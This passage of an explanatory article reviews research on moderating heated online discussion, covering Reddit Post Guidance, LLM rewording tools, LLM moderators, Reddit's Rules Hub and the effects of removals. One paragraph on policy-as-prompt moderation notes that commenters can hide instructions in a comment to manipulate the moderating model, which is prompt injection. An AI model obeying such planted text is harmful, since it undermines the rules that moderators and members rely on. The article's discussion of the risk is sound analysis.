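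If ordinary people write much of the abuse, banning habitual trolls will leave much of it in place. A forum also has to deal with the first hostile comments in a thread before others copy them, and it may help to slow down people who have just quarreled.

Better conduct may spread in the same way. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label comments as humble, neutral or arrogant, where humility means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. They found 3,640 people who, in May 2024, commented both in political subreddits where humble comments outweighed arrogant ones and in subreddits where the reverse was true. Among the more active half, the odds that a comment was humble were about 46% higher in the humbler subreddits, after adjusting for the author, the topic and the comments just before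 it. People may bring a different mood or purpose to each subreddit, so this result does not prove that the subreddit itself caused the difference.

### Checking a draft against the rules

Unlike a notice, which shows everyone the same text, Reddit's Post Guidance feature responds to the user's draft. A community's moderators write rules that match keywords or patterns in the title or body of a post. If a draft breaks a rule while the user is typing, the software shows a message and can also block the post. In r/AskReddit, for example, it can block posts whose titles don't end in a question mark.

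Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested the feature in 33 subreddits over 63 days in 2023. Two of the four researchers worked for Reddit at the time. The experiment enrolled 97,616 people who began to write a post in a desktop browser. Chance decided which half had Post Guidance, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days. The two groups were almost equal in size, so their totals are easy to compare:

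| Posts | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Removed | 30,232 | 21,995 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up, an estimated increase of 5.8% (margin of error 0.6% to 11.2%). Removals fell by more than a quarter, whereas the r/science notice had increased them. The notice attracted extra newcomers, including some who broke the rules, while Post Guidance stopped many unsuitable posts and probably discouraged some people from posting at all.

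Most of the reduction in moderation work came from fewer automatic removals. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer posts and comments by people who had Post Guidance, and other users reported their posts 9.4% less often. Removals by human moderators did not change significantly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think two effects cancelled out, because some people gave up on posts that moderators would have removed, while others learned from the warning how to get a bad post past the filter, for instance by adding punctuation to a forbidden word. Among people who submitted something, moderators removed 17.7% more content per person, which fits this explanation. But Post Guidance itself affected who submitted, so this comparison is weaker than the main one.

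Posts by people with the feature drew 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes. The researchers take this as a sign of better quality, but caution that these posts were competing for attention with posts written without the feature, so the gain could shrink once everybody has it. People with the feature did not become more active in the community. Newcomers benefited about as much as established users, which is surprising for a tool that teaches people the rules.

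Post Guidance's main weakness in contentious discussions is that it relies on matching patterns. It can check for a question mark but cannot tell whether a reply is contemptuous. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that an LLM could enforce rules such as "be kind", but warn that moderators would lose some control. A moderator who writes a pattern knows exactly what it will block, whereas a model's judgement is harder to predict.

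### Rephrasing in a divisive conversation

An LLM can also show the writer a better version of the message. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers recruited 1,574 Americans, paired people who disagreed about gun laws and had each pair discuss the subject in a private text chat.

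In half of the experimental conditions, one person in the pair had help from GPT-3, an early LLM. At every other turn, the software held back that person's message, whether or not it was rude, and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

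Participants whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on feeling understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, which means willingness to respect the views of political opponents in general. In conversations long enough for four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points, but only 44% of participants were in such conversations, and the 6-point estimate assumes that the suggestions did not influence who stayed.

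The people who received the suggestions did not rate the conversation higher, although their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners' did. Neither group changed its views on gun laws any more than people in unassisted conversations did. Argyle and colleagues contacted the participants again nearly three months later and found no lasting effect. They compare this with other brief encounters between opponents, which also seem to need repeating. A forum could repeat the help daily, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep accepting it or whether it works in front of an audience.

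### Suggestions that consider the other side

Unlike a pair in a private chat, people in a forum can leave a discussion with opponents and join one with allies. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied how AI suggestions affect that choice. Their experiments involved 711 Americans in 80 sessions. In each session, people discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds, and could change groups after each round. All the participants were human, but GPT-4o wrote many of the messages they sent.

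The researchers compared two kinds of help. Individual assistance received only the user's opinion and was instructed to reinforce it, even if it was divisive. Relational assistance also received the opinions of the others in the group and was instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying consistent with the user's view. Other sessions had no assistance.

The researchers measured segregation by how closely the opinions of people in the same group matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. Higher scores mean that people mostly talk to those who agree with them. With relational assistance, the score fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, a significant improvement over the unassisted sessions. Individual assistance made no significant difference to the score, but it widened the gap in opinion between groups. It also raised the number of messages by up to 37.9%,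 so a forum that judged the tool by activity would have preferred individual assistance.

Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the groups became more mixed because of who joined and left. In sessions without assistance, people wrote less warmly the further their opinions were from those of the rest of their group. Relational assistance largely removed this tendency. Participants in sessions with relational assistance also wrote more positively when they composed their own messages.

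Huq and colleagues then tried the same approach without a model in 20 further sessions, where a line on the screen told participants to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone. Messages became slightly more positive, but segregation did not fall. This suggests that people need help putting such advice into words during an argument. The evidence is weaker than the main comparison because they ran the extra sessions in May 2026, about nine months after the others, instead of randomly assigning people to all four conditions at the same time.

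### Feedback on intellectual humility

D'Alonzo and colleagues followed their study of Reddit logs with an experiment that tested both feedback on drafts and the tone of the surrounding discussion. They enrolled 513 American social media users and analysed the 355 who completed every step and passed the attention checks. Participants replied to Reddit-style posts that opposed their views on abortion, climate change or immigration, and AI systems playing various characters then answered them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to humble, neutral or arrogant characters, and to receive feedback or not.

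For participants who received feedback, GPT-4.1 judged each draft before it appeared. Humble comments were posted immediately. If a draft was neutral or arrogant, the participant received advice and a suggested rewording, and could then revise the comment or post the original. The researchers scored each posted comment as 1 if it was humble, 0 if neutral and −1 if arrogant. Feedback raised a participant's average score by 0.25, equivalent to one in four of their comments moving from arrogant to neutral or from neutral to humble. It worked in all three settings and did not reduce the number of comments. Participants did not rate themselves as humbler afterwards.

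People also wrote more arrogantly among arrogant characters and more humbly among humble ones. Because participants were randomly assigned to a setting, this supports the idea that people adopt the tone of the discussion around them. But many people in the arrogant setting stopped early because they found it too toxic, and those who remained may have been unusually tolerant of it.

There are two reasons for caution about the effect of feedback. Participants knew they were talking to machines, and they may have found it easier to concede a point than they would have with a person. Also, GPT-4.1 judged the drafts, wrote the suggestions and scored the finished comments. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect wording that GPT-4.1 rates as humble, and human readers might see less improvement. Its ratings agreed only moderately with the human labels, although the researchers think its errors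 made the effect look smaller.

### Whether assisted courtesy hides disagreement

Some evidence counts against the objection that these tools only cover up a conflict, making the thread look calmer while readers learn less about what people think and how strongly they think it. In the experiment on gun laws, assisted participants did not move towards their partner's position, and the rephrased messages covered the same topics as the originals. In the group experiment, people with different opinions kept talking without giving those opinions up.

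However, a rephrased message can stay on topic but make a weaker claim, such as that background checks might save lives rather than that they will. Argyle and colleagues found that the rephrased messages contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, people may have stayed in mixed groups because opponents treated them well, or because the softened messages made it harder to recognize opponents. Measures of tone and group membership cannot distinguish between these explanations.

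Softening can also add a belief that the writer doesn't hold. Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024), in *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, had GPT-4 rewrite about 2,000 disagreeing Reddit replies in six ways meant to show openness. Human raters found the rewrites more receptive than the originals. One method stressed common ground, and the phrases it added most often included "I also think" and "I also believe". Suppose Joel uses such a tool to soften his reply to Mara about Mill Street. The tool keeps his customer count, drops the jibe about cement and adds, "I also believe the street should be quieter." Joel has never wanted a quieter street, but Mara may now offer him a compromise based on that sentence.

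Hostility is sometimes a large part of what a writer means. Kambhatla and colleagues left out the most toxic replies because GPT-4 usually could not rewrite them without changing their meaning. D'Alonzo and colleagues cite critics who argue that civility can suppress justified anger and lead people to avoid subjects such as racism. They chose humility as their goal partly because an angry person can still express it. But their tool also asked people to revise neutral comments, and it flagged at least one comment from 170 of the 175 participants in the feedback group. One of their examples of a neutral comment reports that election workers left ballots unattended in a hotel lobby. A forum that questioned every statement of fact would annoy its members and fill its threads with disclaimers.

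The tools can also make courtesy less informative. Correctly restating an opponent's argument normally shows that someone read it, but a model can write the restatement for someone who didn't. Since suspicion of AI help can lower trust, partners might value assisted courtesy less once they expect such help. A three-minute round or a single chat gives partners little time to become suspicious.

There is little sign that wording help changes people's opinions, but there is good reason to think it sometimes understates them. Understatement is easier to accept in a quarrel about to drive people away than in a discussion already going well. Kambhatla and colleagues found that the more toxic replies benefited most from rewriting, which is another reason to offer help only when a draft is hostile.

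### Whether assisted writers sound alike

If many members use the same model, their comments may also become similar. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, the model wrote 45.1% of the messages sent with individual assistance and 37% of those sent with relational assistance. Participants left 96.3% of the suggestions they used unchanged. Those who relied most on the model also posted the most, so its style could dominate a conversation even though many participants rarely used the model.

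GPT-4's rewrites show what that style might look like. Kambhatla and colleagues found stock phrases in them, such as "I see your", "it sounds like" and "thank you for". They considered the variety reasonable, since only "thank you for" made up more than 10% of the added phrases for any one method. A reader who sees the same openings in thirty comments may still find them repetitive. But similar phrases don't necessarily mean similar ideas, and the assisted messages about gun laws still covered subjects as varied as background checks, school safety and mental health.

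Designers can prompt the model for more varied suggestions. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) instructed its model to write informally, use slang or emojis where suitable and cover different angles. This may make the suggestions less uniform, but they are still in the model's voice. D'Alonzo and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that some uses of AI do not improve online discussion.

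A ban on AI text would shut out members who write poorly in the forum's language. These members may prefer uniform, borrowed wording to being ignored or misread.

A tool could protect variety and meaning by pointing out the problem and leaving the rewriting to the author. It might mark Joel's jibe about cement, explain that the jibe could put off other readers, and leave the customer count alone. It is unclear how many people would act on such advice. The general instruction that Huq and colleagues displayed had only a slight effect on tone, and D'Alonzo and colleagues always paired advice with replacement text, so their experiment cannot show the effect of the advice alone.

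## Deciding what breaks the rules

On Reddit, software often makes the first decision about whether a message breaks a rule. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment that opened with "fellow europoor here" and joked about keeping body fat on until spring. AutoModerator matched "europoor" against a racism filter and removed the comment, but a human moderator reversed the removal.

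AutoModerator removed another comment in the same study because it contained a forbidden word, one human moderator approved it, and a second made the final decision to remove it. If an LLM replaces the keyword filter, only the first step has to change. The model reads the comment alongside the rules and either removes it or flags it for a human, whose decision a colleague can still overturn.

### Disputes in the moderation logs

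A disputed case is a post or comment on which moderators made opposite decisions. To find out how common these are, Alipour and colleagues collected five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits that chose to publish them. The logs record 4.3 million removals and approvals on about 3.7 million comments. Most of the subreddits are political or controversial, such as r/moderatepolitics, r/conspiracy and r/socialism. They suit a study of contentious discussion but don't represent Reddit as a whole. The researchers discarded everything after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to keep LLMs from affecting the results. Bots, which the study counts as moderators, made 44.1% of the decisions.

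Disputed cases account for 13.54% of the decisions, which the researchers describe as one case in seven. But every disputed case contains at least two decisions, so at most about 8% of the comments were disputed. Most comments received only one decision, however, and a second moderator might have disagreed with many of those decisions.

The study gives two figures for bots' involvement in disputes, and they are hard to reconcile. Cases involving at least one bot contain 46.14% of the decisions in disputed cases, yet 87% of disputes began with a bot's decision and ended with a human's. The first figure is a share of decisions and the second is a share of disputes, but that difference can explain the gap only if disputes among humans alone averaged at least 27 decisions each, which seems unlikely. The two figures probably come from different selections of cases. Both still suggest that bots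 are involved in a large share of disputes.

The direction of the bots' mistakes is clearer. Alipour and colleagues conclude that bots remove too much. In disputed cases, bots that made the first decision removed the comment 95.5% of the time, while humans who went first approved it 68.7% of the time. In 93.5% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human, a human approved the comment directly after the bot removed it.

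Some of these reversals may not be corrections, because communities sometimes hold comments back until a human reviews them. The logs include a bot's notice to members that the moderators were filtering all comments by default. The logs also don't show every mistake, since a wrong removal counts as undisputed if no human reviews it.

In 11,587 pairs of opposing decisions by human moderators, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average (margin of error 37 to 65 days). The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. It could also mean that junior moderators hesitate to overrule senior ones. The researchers cannot tell which explanation is right because they treat the last decision as the correct one.

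### What moderators disagree about

Moderators often remove comments without recording why. Alipour and colleagues found usable reasons for only 594,000 comments, and set aside those that moderators had removed or restored along with a whole thread. Among the rest, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Disputed cases also more often involved hate speech, harassment, publishing private information, and brigading, in which a group from one subreddit enters another to disrupt or manipulate its discussions. Comments about suicide made up 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones.

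Most of these violations depend on what the writer meant. A moderator who sees a seemingly naive question about immigration has to guess whether the person wants an answer or is trying to start an argument. By contrast, moderators seldom disagree about spam, missing tags or the length of a title.

Crude filters also caused disputes that had little to do with judgement. In one subreddit, AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter meant to block transgender topics matched the letters "tren". In political subreddits, filters removed comments for words such as "idiot", even when people used them to describe themselves, but human moderators rarely reversed those removals. A low rate of disputes can therefore mean either that the filter works well or that nobody checks it.

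### Measuring how hard a case is

Alipour and colleagues also measured how much the text of a comment helps a model predict the final decision. They used a quantity called pointwise V-information, or PVI:

PVI = log₂ p(label given text) − log₂ p(label)

The label is the final decision, either approve or remove. The first term uses the probability that a trained model assigns to that decision given the comment's text. The second uses the probability without the text, which is how common the decision is.

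Suppose moderators removed a comment, and half of all comments in the sample were removed, so p(label) is 0.5. If the model reads the comment and gives removal a probability of 0.8, the PVI is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or −0.32 + 1 = 0.68. The PVI is positive because the text made the correct label easier to predict. If the model gives removal a probability of only 0.3, the PVI is −1.74 + 1 = −0.74, because the text made the correct label harder to predict. One comment in the study said that, after some doubts, "it was a good experiment". It scored −2.89, meaning the model gave removal a probability of less than 7%. Moderators removed it anyway, and the reason isn't clear from the text.

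Comments that humans disputed among themselves had lower scores than comments that humans handled without dispute, while comments in disputes between bots and humans had higher scores. A more capable first filter could therefore prevent many of the disputes that keyword bots cause, but disputes between humans would be harder to prevent.

PVI depends on the model that does the predicting, so the researchers go too far when they say it proves that human disputes are intrinsically difficult and that more capable models may not be enough. They used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and gave it only the comment. A stronger model that was also given the thread and the writer's earlier posts might predict some of the same cases easily.

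### How well language models apply a community's rules

In a direct test, Alipour and colleagues gave six LLMs a subreddit's name, description and rules together with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They used 24,000 cases, half of which had ended in removal. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance on removals and approvals. A perfect score is 1, and a coin toss would score about 0.5. Four of the six models scored as follows:

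| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed among humans | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

On cases that humans disputed, Llama 70B did about as well as chance. But the score of 0.61 on cases where no moderator disagreed is also poor, so disputes explain only part of the models' poor performance. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which would probably score higher. But no model can recover facts that the researchers left out of the prompt, such as what the comment was replying to.

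Written rules also leave out much of what moderators enforce. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) looked for these hidden criteria in comments that moderators of 97 subreddits had removed in 2016 and 2017. ChatGPT identified removed comments with an F1 score of 0.56 when told only that a comment came from Reddit, 0.70 when given the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when given the name and the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each subreddit's past removals scored 0.81, which suggests that past decisions contained information missing from the rules.

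The rules helped in some communities, though the averages don't show it. In r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, though the trained model reached 0.82. Moderators there often removed questions such as whether to start a particular player, probably under a rule against threads about one's own team. In r/Games, moderators often removed criticism of game companies, which no obvious rule forbids.

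Kim and colleagues also found that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word "mod". The 90% figure is inflated because the researchers built their data so that half of all comments were removals, whereas moderators normally remove about 5%. At the normal rate, it corresponds to roughly a third of such comments, which is still a lot for a word that members need to discuss how moderators run the forum.

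A model trained on such a record will copy the habit. The researchers used chatbots to help write 50 harmless comments containing "mod", and 16 of their 60 trained classifiers flagged every one. A community therefore has to choose between a model that follows the written rules but misses unwritten ones that members value, and a model that follows past practice, including practices the moderators might not defend in public.

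### Newer tests of single rules

Some more recent tests measure whether a model can apply one stated rule rather than judging harm in general. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older models on the same texts under three separate criteria: offensive wording, the writer's harmful intent, and practical instructions for causing harm.

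On a set of comments from news sites, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those with offensive wording, but its overall accuracy was only 63% because it flagged so many acceptable ones. The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted words despite instructions to ignore them. When the criterion was intent, GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of violations. The exact percentages are uncertain because the labels came from another LLM's ratings, which the researchers checked against human judgements on a sample. Both errors still matter for forums, because an LLM that flags someone for calling himself an idiot makes the same mistake as a keyword filter, and one that misses politely worded malice fails on the trolling cases that moderators dispute most.

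*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models on rules that interact, using 2,166 combinations of images and text and 93 rules from platforms' public policies. The models could often spot relevant evidence, but they had more difficulty working out how one rule modified another, recognising that they lacked enough information to decide, and changing their answer when given the missing context.

Models and people tend to find the same cases hard. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and AI reasoning models chose between pairs of posts containing slurs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the same choice as the person in 80.8% of pairs. The models matched people in 84–97% of pairs when the two slurs differed most in offensiveness, but in only 49–60% when both posts used the same slur. Only one person judged each pair, so the study doesn't show how often two people would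 have agreed on the hard ones.

### What accuracy means when moderators disagree

Scoring a model's accuracy means assuming that each comment has one right answer. Under the rule "be civil", one moderator may remove Joel's jibe about carrying cement and another may leave it up, and neither has misread the rule. If the model's decision matches the first moderator's, it is wrong by the second moderator's standard.

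O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work for Reddit, propose in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* to ask instead whether the written rules can justify a decision. They had an LLM audit more than 193,000 decisions that another LLM had made on past Reddit content. The auditor had to cite a rule before judging whether a decision was defensible, and to say whether the rules could also support the opposite decision.

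In a random sample from 398 communities, the model's F1 score for agreement with human moderators was 45.7%, but the auditor found 92.3% of its decisions defensible. In 18.3% of cases, the rules could have supported either decision. When the model approved something a moderator removed, the auditor found the approval defensible about 80% of the time. In about 6% of cases, the model and the moderator agreed on a decision that the auditor thought the rules could not justify.

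The gap between 45.7% and 92.3% exaggerates the point. F1 doesn't count correct decisions to leave up ordinary comments, but the defensibility score does, and ordinary comments probably make up most of the sample. Vague rules also make decisions easy to defend. A moderator could remove rude comments from shopkeepers and leave equally rude ones from cyclists, and an auditor who judged each comment separately would find every decision defensible.

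O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions against three versions of a set of rules, each with a different level of detail. More specific rules reduced the share of cases that could go either way by 10.8 percentage points. Moderators can therefore settle some disputes in advance by adding examples and exceptions, although the researchers warn that very specific rules create loopholes.

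They also propose letting a model act alone only where at least 90% of its decisions are defensible and no more than 15% are ambiguous. In tests on past data, this rule would have automated 78.6% of decisions and reduced the measured risk by 64.9%. Reddit had not deployed the system when they wrote. The rule needs to be based on groups of past decisions because a model's confidence in a single answer is a poor guide. O'Herlihy and Català found that this confidence stayed between 95% and 99% even when repeated runs reversed the verdict.

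### Whose judgement a model matches

A forum's members may draw the line in a different place from its moderators, even when the rule is clear. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared judgments of ten real comments from AOL's comment sections by 863 registered users, the AI system that screened comments there, and the paid professionals who made the final decisions. The comments included two examples each of violence, private information, hate speech, sexual material and personal attacks.

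Users would have published the comments 66% of the time. The AI system was inclined to publish seven of the ten comments, and the professionals published five. Users agreed with the AI system in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%, partly because users and the AI system were both more lenient than the professionals. If users had published two-thirds of the comments at random, they would have matched the AI system 56% of the time and the professionals 50%.

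The AI system and the professionals disagreed on four comments, including both examples of hate speech. Users often objected more to removing a comment than to calling it toxic. In 35% of their decisions to publish, users said the comment was toxic but not toxic enough to remove.

Ten comments are too few to support general claims about any category, and users saw them without the surrounding thread. The AI system could also be lenient because a professional would check the comments it chose to publish after they appeared. Still, the study shows that "agreement with humans" doesn't fully describe an AI moderator's performance. Developers have to specify which humans, because a system that agrees with members may let through comments that trained staff would block.

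### Giving the rules to a model as a prompt

Platforms used to turn rules into software slowly. Policy staff wrote the rules, other people labelled thousands of examples, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. Policy-as-prompt moderation instead gives the written rules to an LLM as instructions. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that contains the task, the policy and the content to judge. Its example also includes account details such as the name, follower count and recent posts. Moderators can change enforcement by editing the prompt, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains that they can add sample comments that do and do not break each rule.

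Unlike a keyword filter, an LLM can tell "entrenched" from a comment about transgender people, and it can attempt to apply vague rules such as "be kind". It can also sort thousands of comments while every volunteer is asleep, and apply the same instructions to each one, whereas human moderators differ from one another. But small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's decisions. When Alipour and colleagues tried 11 versions of their prompt on four models, the scores varied, though less so for the larger of the two Qwen models.

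A community's rules are also only one layer of the instructions the model receives. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which instructions from the model's developer take priority over those from companies that build on the model, which take priority over those from users. Suppose a support forum for people who have left violent partners lets members quote the threats they received. If a higher layer tells the model to treat all threats as dangerous, it may flag those posts even though the forum's rules allow them. The moderators may not be able to see the instruction that caused the problem. Commenters can also try to manipulate the model by hiding instructions in a comment, which is called prompt injection.

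Neumann and colleagues worry most that moderators will lose expertise if they stop judging cases. Volunteers learn what their community tolerates by reading comments, arguing over the doubtful ones and revising the rules afterwards. If a model judges cases for them, they may be slower to notice changes in the community and may write worse rules. They may also start wording the rules to suit the model instead of the members. The researchers therefore want LLMs only to assist or supplement human decisions.

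If a model takes over the easy cases, new moderators will have fewer to practise on before they face the hard ones. This argument is based on how communities work, not on an experiment. There is some support for it in the moderation logs, where senior moderators often reverse their juniors' decisions, and juniors presumably learn from this.

However, judging thousands of obvious violations may not teach anyone much. AutoModerator and other bots already made 44% of the decisions in those logs, and the moderators whom Abonizio and colleagues interviewed said that removals left them too little time to coach members. A team could let a model handle spam and keep discussing the doubtful cases together. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to the most experienced ones. Moderators also seem to care about control. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) cites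 interviews with 26 moderators of Facebook groups, who cared more about making the final decision themselves than about an automated tool's accuracy.

### Why a good detector can make mostly wrong removals

An AI moderator that removes comments by itself faces the same problem as a detector of AI-written text, because most comments break no rule. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, of which 3% break a rule. Its AI moderator catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments:

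| | Break a rule | Follow the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model removes | 270 | 485 | 755 |
| Model leaves up | 30 | 9,215 | 9,245 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The model makes 270 correct removals and 485 wrong ones, so nearly two-thirds of the comments it removes broke no rules. Yet it classifies 94.9% of all comments correctly. A model that never removed anything would be correct about 97% of them, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. For 90% of its removals to be correct, the first model would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of acceptable comments to about 0.3%.

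The same model looks much better as an assistant. If it sends the 755 comments it flags to human moderators instead of removing them, the moderators read only those instead of all 10,000 and still see 270 of the 300 violations. They would have to read carefully, though, because approving every removal the model suggests would bring back all 485 wrongful removals.

Tests on balanced samples hide this problem. Removed comments made up half of the test samples used by Alipour and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, so false alarms seem much less serious in those tests than they would in an ordinary thread.

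### Whose speech classifiers penalise

False alarms affect some groups more than others. Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, review evidence that human labellers rate comments with features of African American English as toxic more often than other comments. In that dialect, for instance, "I saw his ass" can simply mean "I saw him". Classifiers trained on those labels then flag Black writers more often. Some language software has even classified the dialect as Danish.

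An average error rate can hide such a difference. In the example above, suppose speakers of one dialect wrote 10% of the acceptable comments, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of theirs but only 4% of everyone else's. The overall rate would still be 5%, but those speakers would have written 136 of the 485 wrongly removed comments, or 28%. A forum can detect this only by checking error rates separately for different groups of writers, which is difficult when it doesn't know who they are.

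Developers can reduce the bias by reminding labellers, in their instructions, of the writer's likely dialect and by using more varied training data. Carstens and Friess argue that these changes don't go far enough, because a filter for vulgarity would still favour people whose culture values restraint, even if it handled every dialect correctly. They note that people with little power have often used disruptive language to draw attention to their concerns.

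Their argument is strongest against filters that treat swearing as a violation in itself. It is weaker against rules on personal attacks, because such attacks can silence members of the same groups. A forum can allow a resident to call the Mill Street plan "bullshit" and still forbid her to call Mara an idiot. Most of the evidence on dialect comes from classifiers that predate today's LLMs. An LLM can follow an instruction to ignore swearing, but the tests by Zhang and colleagues are a reason to check that it does.

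### Reddit's Rules Hub

In August 2026, Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub, a policy-as-prompt moderation system that uses LLMs to judge whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a community's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

Moderators choose which rules the system enforces and what happens when it finds a violation. According to Reddit's description, quoted by Social Media Today, the system can send the content to the moderators' queue, filter it or remove it. Moderators can try a rule on older posts before they switch it on, and can read the reason for each action in the logs.

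Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities, then made it available to all new subreddits. It planned a broader release later in 2026 but said the system was not ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities. Reddit intends Rules Hub and its related tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that AutoModerator's other functions will stay, and that Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

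Some moderators doubt that Rules Hub can replace AutoModerator. ZURB, a design company, quotes one who called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. One complaint does not show how common the problem is, but it fits the evidence that written rules cover only part of what moderators do. Coverage of the launch includes no error rates from Reddit for the trials, so moderators will have to measure performance themselves.

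Trying a rule on old posts is a good start if moderators look beyond how often the system matches their past decisions. A perfect match could mean the system has copied a habit, such as removing every complaint about moderators. They would learn more by having two people judge a sample of ordinary comments without seeing the system's answers, then counting how many acceptable ones it would have removed.

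A system can remove posts automatically under some rules and send them to the moderation queue under others. Automatic removal is relatively safe for spam and formatting violations, because moderators rarely disagree about them and the writer can usually fix the problem and post again. Moderators disagree much more about trolling, harassment and hate speech, so when a model flags a post for one of these, it is better to have a human read the thread.

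## What removal and explanation do to behaviour

Removing a rude comment cleans up the thread, whether the commenter then writes more carefully, repeats the offence or leaves. According to design principles for online communities by Kiesler and colleagues, which Srinivasan and colleagues review, people accept a sanction more readily if they think it is fair and can save face, but deleting their comment may provoke them to post something worse. CMV follows some of this advice by allowing appeals, but its usual removal notice doesn't help commenters save face, as it could by suggesting that they may not have known the rule.

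### Removals on ChangeMyView

Srinivasan and colleagues studied removals by 43 moderators that affected 12,481 people. They began with an ordinary before-and-after analysis of 2,752 removals, comparing the ten comments each person wrote in other discussions before the offence with the ten after the removal. Commenters broke fewer rules afterwards, swore less, won more deltas, received more upvotes and commented more often. However, their rate of violations had been climbing before the removal, so their anger may simply have peaked.

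To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the delay between an offence and its removal, which was longer than two hours in about 40% of cases. They call this method "delayed feedback". For example, Joel might insult Mara at noon and have the comment removed by a moderator at three o'clock. He posts in other threads at two and again at half past three. He wrote both of these comments after the insult, so the insult cannot explain a difference between them, but he had more time to calm down before the second.

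The researchers therefore paired each person like Joel with someone whose comment stayed up slightly longer. Ana, say, also broke a rule at noon, but the moderators didn't remove her comment until four. She too posts at two and at half past three, and at half past three nobody has sanctioned her yet. The effect of the removal is the difference between the two changes:

effect of removal = Joel's change − Ana's change

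Suppose 20% of the comments that people like Joel write just before the removal break a rule, and that this share falls to 10% just after. For people like Ana, it falls from 20% to 18% over the same period. Of the 10-point fall among people like Joel, time then accounts for 2 points and the removal for 8.

Srinivasan and colleagues found 775 such pairs who had commented in other discussions and 1,139 who had commented in the discussion where the offence took place. In both groups, removal made the author's next comment less likely to break a rule. They found no causal effect on swearing, persuasion, approval or engagement. For example, comments in the original discussion grew longer after a removal, but so did the matched users' comments.

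These null results are weak evidence that removal has no wider benefits. Only about 1% of replies on CMV win a delta, so 775 comments would earn about eight deltas, too few to detect anything but a very large change. The method also covers only one comment before the removal and one after, so it cannot show how long the improvement lasted.

The finding on violations has limits too. It covers only people who commented during the gap, who were unusually active and broke rules more often than other sanctioned members. Part of the effect could also come from how moderators work. A moderator who comes to remove one comment may notice and remove others the same person has already posted nearby, which would make the comments before the removal look worse than those after it. This is less likely to explain the improvement in other discussions.

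Sanctioned members left CMV at somewhat higher rates than other members, even after the researchers adjusted for how active each member had been. Nobody knows whether those who left would have become good contributors.

### Automated deletion at Facebook

Facebook's software often acts at once, leaving no delay to study. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) instead compared comments on either side of a score threshold. One of them worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. A classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from the default view, and above a higher one it deleted the comment and warned the author. Comments just below and just above the deletion threshold are almost alike, so a sudden difference in what happens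 next is probably due to the deletion.

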